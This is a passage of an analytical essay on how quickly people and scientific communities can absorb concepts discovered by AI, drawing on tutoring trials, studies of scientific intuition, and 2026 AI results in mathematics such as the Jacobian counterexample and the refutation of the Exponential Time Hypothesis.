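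*Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012) is a larger study by the same two researchers. Its 150 participants were again college students, so it provides no direct evidence about experts. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* gives another possible explanation for the delay, which is that students may learn counterintuitive ideas less well. That would slow them down even if the old intuition had gone. However, the students who answered most accurately were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements, which is some evidence against this explanation.

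*Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) compared ten science professors with non-professors of similar age. The professors took 0.46 seconds longer over counterintuitive statements than over intuitive ones, while the non-professors took 0.72 seconds longer. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with only ten professors the study could easily have missed a real one. The professors were clearly more accurate. Their accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on the counterintuitive statements, while the non-professors' fell by 20.

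Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that many of the statements also lay outside the scientists' own fields. A physicist, for example, may rarely think about whether coral is alive. In Shtulman and Young's experiment, 138 students took a short tutorial that explained the science and refuted common mistakes. The students then answered counterintuitive questions more accurately but no faster.

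Half a second hardly matters to someone who has time to check an AI's reasoning, as long as they reach the right answer. Both the scientists and the students who had taken the tutorial could do so more often. Conceptual change may therefore be good enough for legibility even if it never feels natural. But someone supervising a machine in a hurry, or while tired, might be more likely to fall back on the old idea.

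### Which kind do machines discover?

In *Science v. Intuition*, Shtulman (2014) distinguishes scientific discoveries that people can understand within an existing way of thinking from those that require a new one. People can easily add a new planet to their picture of the solar system, but they need a different picture to understand that the earth goes round the sun.

The signs of sex in retinal photographs and the invented wing bars are new concepts that, like the new planet, people can learn without giving up a belief. Doctors already knew what blood vessels and the optic nerve were, and had to learn only which details differ between men and women.

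AlphaZero's concepts used familiar chess ideas but sometimes went against what players had learned to expect. The failed lesson about giving up material for space seems to be a small example of this conflict. Younger Go professionals also improved more than older ones after 2016, perhaps because they had fewer habits to unlearn, though they may also have spent more time with Go programs.

Experience may therefore be a disadvantage in learning some machine-discovered concepts. People have no everyday intuitions about how proteins fold, so a beginner has none to unlearn, while an expert may have strong expectations that turn out to be wrong. But the beginner has too little knowledge for a new concept to build on.

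The few concepts people have learned from neural networks so far are a biased sample. Schut and colleagues discarded candidates that a weaker network couldn't learn quickly, and Delavari and colleagues taught only signs they could put into words. Both choices probably favoured concepts that fit what people already know. We don't know how many of the excluded concepts would require conceptual change.

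Even a few concepts that require conceptual change could slow people down considerably. Suppose a person can learn three ordinary concepts a day but needs 100 days for each of these harder ones. If ten in every 1,000 concepts are hard, those ten take 1,000 days and the other 990 take 330 days, so one per cent of the concepts take up about three quarters of the learning time.

The harder concepts might still be worth learning first. Someone who has replaced the idea of a force that runs out can then learn about orbits, collisions and pendulums fairly easily. Such a change is worth the 100 days if it makes hundreds of ordinary concepts easier to learn, but people may reasonably leave it in the backlog if it helps with only one.

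### AI tutors

Hake's results suggest that better teaching can speed up even difficult learning, and AI could make good teaching much cheaper. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching for 194 Harvard physics students over two weeks. Each student used the tutor in one week and attended a class in the other. Experienced instructors taught the classes, using the kind of interactive teaching that had done well in Hake's survey. The lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The team published the trial in a journal as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025).

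Because every student tried both methods, differences between students can't explain the result. But each topic took only one lesson, so the trial doesn't show whether students would learn twice as much over a whole course, or how much they would remember a year later.

The tutor also had a lot of help from people. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for his class and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Kestin could write those notes because he understood the physics and knew where students usually go wrong, so nobody could write such notes for a concept that only a machine has.

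Later trials combine AI with human tutors. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a 2025 trial in which Google's LearnLM tutored 165 students aged 13 to 15 in maths, with a human tutor approving or editing its replies before students saw them. This trial and a second one both found that AI could improve students' results in live maths tutoring by chat. For a machine-discovered concept, however, a human tutor wouldn't know which replies to correct. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* reviews four recent randomised trials and is also positive about learning, but it raises concerns about accuracy and students becoming dependent on the systems.

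### When help replaces learning

That last concern has experimental support. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students worked without AI, some could use a version of GPT-4 that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and some could use a version that gave hints instead of answers. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

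| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% more | About the same |

The students who did best in practice learned no more than those who had no AI, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't improve the teaching. Anyone who measured learning by students' scores with the tutor's help would have concluded that the tutor more than doubled their ability.

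A person who checks an AI's reasoning with an AI assistant may follow every step and answer questions correctly without learning any of the concepts involved. This is a serious problem for keeping AI legible. To find out whether the human vocabulary has grown, researchers have to test people without the assistant.

GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, and a better tutor might produce real gains. But the ordinary chatbot seems to have done harm because it gave students answers they would otherwise have had to work out, and a stronger model can do that for more problems. Students still seem to use AI this way. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on students who use AI for maths, as part of growing evidence that students are skipping the mental work that leads to learning.

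The results from Harvard and Turkey are compatible. The Harvard tutor followed a carefully planned lesson and replaced a class, while the Turkish students used AI during practice that would probably have taught them something anyway. The trials suggest that AI can speed up or slow down learning, depending on whether it makes people do the thinking or does it for them.

None of these tutoring trials taught a concept that was new to humanity. The grandmasters and ophthalmologists learned things that no person had known, but they did so without an AI tutor. So there is no direct evidence that AI tutors can help people learn machine-discovered concepts faster.

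Even a tutor that doubled this rate might not help for long. In the earlier model, where the legibility cost is about ln(*D* / *L*), doubling *L*, the number of concepts people have learned, lowers the cost by ln 2, or about 0.7. If discoveries double every year while people learn at a steady rate, this reduction would offset only about one year of discovery. If discoveries also come at a steady rate, the reduction would be permanent.

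## How fast communities absorb discoveries

No single person has to learn every machine-discovered concept. If a hospital's AI reasons about scans, blood tests and genes, a radiologist, a haematologist and a geneticist can each follow the part they know. So H can mean the concepts of one overseer or those of a whole community, which knows far more concepts and can add new ones far faster. The earlier estimate was that a hard-working learner on unfamiliar ground could learn 450 new concepts a year. At that rate, a thousand people who each learned different concepts would add 450,000 a year. But none of them alone could follow a decision that drew on all of these concepts, and somebody would have to know whom to ask about each concept.

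### Knowing whom to ask

The philosopher Hilary Putnam named this arrangement the division of linguistic labour. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he says he cannot tell an elm from a beech. The two words still refer to different trees when he uses them, because he defers to other speakers who can tell the trees apart. Similarly, many people buy and wear gold, but only a few need to know how to test for it.

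Deferring to experts lets Putnam order an elm or repeat the news that elms are dying. It doesn't help him classify the next tree he sees, so in the sense used here, his community has the concept but he doesn't. Deferring is enough for someone who supervises a tree-sorting program and has time to call a botanist, but not for someone who must approve each decision within seconds.

Mathematicians depend on each other in this way too. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) admits he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a famous result about checking proofs by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. He writes that you sometimes have to trust the authors and "others who hopefully have read the paper". If those others haven't read it, a whole field may be relying on a proof that only its authors have checked.

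If a machine discovered a chess concept and labelled it "super_chess_37", players could easily use the label consistently by asking the program each time whether it applied. They would be deferring to the program as Putnam defers to experts, but no person would be able to recognise the concept. A community's vocabulary has therefore grown only when at least one person can use the concept without the machine, and preferably several, so that the concept isn't lost when one retires.

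### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, or they can master a narrower field and work with people who know the rest.

US patent records show that, over the last quarter of the twentieth century, the age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade. The average team grew by about 17% a decade, and inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel prizewinners and other celebrated inventors were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas at the end of the century than at its start.

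If teams grow by 17% a decade, they double in about 44 years. Understanding a decision based on the same knowledge would presumably take more people too, and they would have to understand each other. Two specialists form one pair, while ten form 45, and each pair that has to work together needs some shared concepts.

These trends could have other causes. Cheap travel and email make large teams easier to run, and employers may demand more degrees. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a better test, because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to a large body of research they had hardly seen. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) compares the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong with those where they had been weak. After 1990, teams grew more in the strong subfields, and researchers there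 specialised more and cited more Soviet papers. So mathematicians did absorb a large body of unfamiliar research, but they needed larger teams and more specialisation to do it, as Jones's theory predicts.

New concepts can also reduce the burden. A physics student learns Newton's laws from a textbook, in modern notation, without reading Newton or the theories he replaced. Jones's figures show only that, on balance, inventors have had more to learn.

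Adding people doesn't necessarily help a field notice what is new. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when researchers published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when they published 100,000. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers seldom moved up it. Chu and Evans suggest that overwhelmed readers fall back on well-known papers.

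Citations are a rough guide to what people have learned. Researchers stop citing an idea once it becomes common knowledge. The top 1% also contains more papers in a bigger field, so more papers may be finding a wide readership than before. Chu and Evans also found that papers in large fields are less "disruptive", meaning that authors who cite such a paper are more likely to cite its predecessors too. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli object in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* that this measure falls automatically as reference lists get longer. Their objection doesn't affect the figures on how citations are distributed among papers.

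If Chu and Evans are right about attention, a flood of discoveries not only lengthens the backlog but also makes people worse at picking out the most valuable concepts in it. Much of the optimism in the two-speed model depended on people doing this well.

### 722 manuscripts

In one evening in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Fortnow (2026) reported the next day in *Open No More* that the manuscripts solved 372 open problems, fewer than a tenth of those the model had tried. The results included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and a way of multiplying *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps. Fortnow thought that, if the proofs were right, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

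About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Such a check shows that a theorem is true without teaching anyone why. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* describes the mathematician Terence Tao's distinction between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI has greatly sped up generation and verification, but digestion, in which people turn the proof into understanding, is in Tao's words "subjective and human-paced".

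Two months later, there seems to be no count of how many of the 372 solutions people have explained or simplified. Fortnow expected that processing them would take a while, and two weeks after the release he was hearing complaints that OpenAI had written them up badly.

Even the reader best prepared to understand a discovery may need time to absorb it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that when two players sharing quantum particles play several copies of certain games at once, their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. Yuen left open whether the chance falls exponentially, and an OpenAI model has since proved that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen notes that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped, but expects to need some time to digest the techniques it uses from there.

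If a good explanation takes a specialist three months, explaining all 372 solutions would take 93 years of specialist work. The world's mathematicians could easily do that much if any of them could explain any proof. But perhaps only a dozen people know the background to a given problem, and some of them will have several other solutions to explain. Specialisation gives the community a large vocabulary but leaves few people able to extend any one part of it.

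Some AI-assisted results are easier to absorb because a person worked through them before publishing. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) disproves a recent conjecture in cryptography using a core idea that ChatGPT found. Jin describes verifying the proof and reorganising it for clarity. This slows publication a little but saves every later reader some work.

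### A counterexample explained in a day

Mathematicians have absorbed some machine discoveries very quickly. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It held that if such a map never gives two inputs the same output when they are close enough together, it never gives two distant inputs the same output either.

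On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) records that computer-checked verifications appeared the same day. Anyone can check the main point by hand: the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

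The formula still looked like a miracle, because meeting the condition on nearby inputs requires about 1,300 coefficients in a calculation to be zero, and three polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Other mathematicians soon explained the example geometrically. On 21 July Tao published a more elementary explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new.

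Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic polynomial *Q* to get a cubic. If the result is (*z* − 1)(*z* − 2)(*z* − 3), then *L* could have been any of the three factors, with *Q* the product of the other two, so three different inputs give the same output. But if we know that *L* was close to *z* − 1, then it must have been *z* − 1. Multiplication can therefore give the same output for distant inputs while giving different outputs for nearby ones, which is the property a counterexample needs.

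Two problems remain. Doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the product unchanged, and if *L* and *Q* share a root, even nearby inputs become hard to separate. Tao removes both by requiring a quantity called the resultant to equal 1. The resultant is a standard expression built from the coefficients of two polynomials, and it is zero exactly when they share a root.

The rest is mostly counting. *L* has two coefficients and *Q* has three, so five numbers describe each pair. Fixing the resultant leaves four dimensions, and fixing one suitable coefficient of the cubic leaves three, matching the cubic's three other coefficients. Finally, Tao has to show that the permitted pairs, which form a curved shape in five-dimensional space, are equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, so that three freely chosen numbers can label them. There are essentially three ways to fix the coefficient, and only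 one gives this equivalence. Tao can verify it by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

To follow this, mathematicians had to learn a new use of old concepts. Polynomial multiplication, resultants and changes of variable were familiar, but nobody had combined them for this purpose. If the counterexample contains a new concept, it is probably in the step that Tao could check but not explain. The whole construction would also become a concept in the sense used here if mathematicians could use it to find other counterexamples. The two-variable case, where the conjecture is still open, would be an obvious place to try.

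People absorb such an explanation at different times, and they don't all want the same one. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026) explain which terms appear in Fable's formula but call its coefficients an open problem. Tao's derivation produces those coefficients, up to a simple change of variables. The three researchers may not have seen it, or they may have wanted an explanation that relied less on calculation.

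### A hypothesis that fell in October

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying all combinations takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Since 1999, researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method whose exponent grows slightly slower than *n*, roughly like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

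According to the provenance note for Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic posted the paper on Hexagon, a mathematics repository that screens papers but doesn't review them. The entry is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

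Outsiders soon understood the argument better. By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Within four weeks, a blogger with a doctorate in physics outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026). A month after the announcements, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

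The eighteen-page proof contains around a thousandth of the words that Claude wrote while searching for it. Much of that search presumably went into failed ideas, which readers of the proof can skip. People can therefore learn such a result far faster than they or the machine could discover it, as in the experiments with Metagol's rules.

AI also helped people digest the result. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore definitions, but they credit themselves with the main ideas behind the "constructions and abstractions". If that is accurate, people supplied the abstractions that made the machines' result easy to follow, so digesting a result can create new concepts as well as pass on those a machine already used.

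The refutation removed an assumption behind hundreds of other results, perhaps thousands. Each shows that some other problem can't be solved quickly if the hypothesis is true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) repaired many of them within weeks by using a weaker assumption that Stearns and Hunt had proposed in 1990. This assumption allows the exponent for 3-SAT to grow more slowly than *n*, but not as slowly as *n*<sup>0.99</sup>, *n*<sup>0.999</sup> or any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it.

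Most of the old bounds then survive almost unchanged. For example, if the exponent for a problem had to grow like *n*<sup>0.5</sup>, it must still grow faster than *n*<sup>0.49</sup> and *n*<sup>0.499</sup>. Finer distinctions are lost because the weaker assumption doesn't determine logarithmic factors in an exponent. So a result that made headlines as the end of decades of research required specialists to replace one assumption with another that was 36 years old.

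Knowing the new algorithm gives nobody a practical advantage. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best proven speed tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and conditions. The observable universe contains about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm of a related type gains anything below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables. A program restricted to the methods people knew in September would do just as well on every puzzle that anyone could write down. Excluding the discovery would therefore have a legibility cost of zero, even though it changed what researchers believe.

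The Jacobian conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis were famous, and many capable people wanted to understand what had happened to them. Most of the 372 problems have far smaller audiences. On Chu and Evans's account, the best-known results will get the attention and the others will have to wait. These two cases therefore probably show how fast mathematicians can absorb a discovery when they try, rather than how fast they usually do.

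### Results without new concepts

A reader can understand every step of a proof without learning a reusable concept from it. In 1985 Fortnow's adviser asked him to read a manuscript proving the switching lemma, an important result about circuits. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition, Fortnow "had nothing." He says he only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

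In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a piece of research in which finding the right definitions was the main achievement and the rest followed "more or less organically". Counting only theorems would miss most of the value of such work.

The 372 solutions may therefore contain far fewer than 372 new concepts. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that people already know. If the same were true of OpenAI's solutions, only about four would need something new. The 99% is a guess, and the model worked on problems that had resisted known methods for years, so more than four could need new concepts. There could still be few enough new concepts for mathematicians to learn them all while leaving hundreds of the proofs unread.

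The most direct argument that machines lack this kind of creativity appeared on 13 July 2026, a week before the Jacobian counterexample. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that AI systems are good at searching within a vocabulary people have given them but rarely decide to extend it. They call this the vocabulary gap. They also describe a verifier gap, the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value will appear only later, in problems nobody can yet state.

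They propose two conditions for a useful new concept. One is that it must save more than it costs across a family of problems:

length of the definition + total length of solutions using it < total length of solutions without it

A 100-line definition that shortens each proof by 10 lines saves more lines than it adds once it has been used in more than ten proofs. The concept must also make it possible to solve some problems that the same amount of searching could not solve before.

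The later results in mathematics fit their claim fairly well. People had posed the questions in existing vocabulary, and a checker could mark the answers, which is the setting where Cao and Yang say AI does best. Tao rebuilt the Jacobian counterexample from old tools, and the repair after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved needed only an assumption from 1990. In June, even the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that the models don't understand "why it is that we're doing what we're doing" and have no broader agendas. King also considers it an unsolved challenge to make a machine transform its own language and invent concepts its designers didn't specify, although the programs AM and EURISKO attempted this decades ago.

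But a machine that solves a problem someone else posed may still invent new concepts along the way. A long proof may contain a new definition that would be useful elsewhere, and nobody will know until a person or another program tries it. Researchers could search OpenAI's release for definitions that the model introduced, then test whether adding them to the standard vocabulary shortens other proofs or makes new ones possible. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the 2026 results how often machines invent mathematical concepts.

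Whether a concept meets the condition about searching also depends on who is searching. Machines can often make up for a missing concept by computing more, so the same concept might meet the condition for people but not for machines. As computers become cheaper, AI may have less need to invent concepts and may be better able to produce results that people, but not machines, need concepts to follow.

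Cao and Yang's claim that models inherit their concepts from the data people train them on is weaker outside mathematics. AlphaZero learned chess without human games and still developed concepts that were new to grandmasters. CIGOL proposed the relation "adjacent" without having been given it. Cao and Yang acknowledge that some programs already build up libraries of reusable parts within narrow fields, and they could answer that people gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and the goal of winning. That is true, but it means that a system can find concepts people lack even when its rules and goal are fixed.

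The bottleneck argument holds only if machines increasingly depend on such concepts. In mathematics, they may mostly be producing long arguments in familiar terms. People can fall behind on those too, but they would lack reading time and good explanations more than vocabulary.

### Understanding as the goal

Many mathematicians consider reading and understanding results to be the purpose of mathematics. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said AI companies were harming the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

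Later that month, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) made recommendations based on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It describes human understanding of mathematics as "of paramount importance" and recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. But when it announced the result on 3-SAT, it arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof.

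Fortnow's answer to a related complaint, about OpenAI's writing, is also a reasonable reply to the medallists. He points out that people have always published messy proofs and that clearer ones often followed. For example, an easier proof of the PCP theorem came more than a decade after the original. He adds that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help. This is a good reason to expect mathematicians to digest new proofs faster, but in the past they never received hundreds of messy proofs in one evening.

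Another reply is that a solution can be valuable before anyone understands it. If a new algorithm made weather forecasts faster, forecasters would benefit immediately. Solving a problem may be a good measure of usefulness even though it is a poor proxy for understanding. The medallists' complaint is strongest for results like the Jacobian counterexample, which have no obvious use except to teach people something.

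Daniel Litt is more hopeful about the mathematicians themselves. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he imagines a human mathematician wandering through a library that superintelligent AIs have filled with every possible proof. The mathematician would still have to decide which books were worth reading. In The Washington Post's article, Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, similarly suggests that mathematicians may spend more of their time creating definitions, developing insight and judging which ideas are deep.

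Researchers are more likely to put effort into absorbing discoveries if their employers reward it. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes hiring guidelines that a group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed. Departments would consider at most three works that a candidate produced from July 2026 onwards, and would test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them. This would remove most of the reward for publishing large numbers of AI-written papers. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where mathematicians can examine, discuss and correct AI-produced results.

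Both ideas would help the community learn faster by letting mathematicians spend more of their existing time on understanding, without requiring any individual to learn faster. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, still believes that settling whether P equals NP, the central question of the field, will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own. He has also stopped predicting what AI will prove next, after failing in 2022 to imagine that it would be finding proofs itself within five years.
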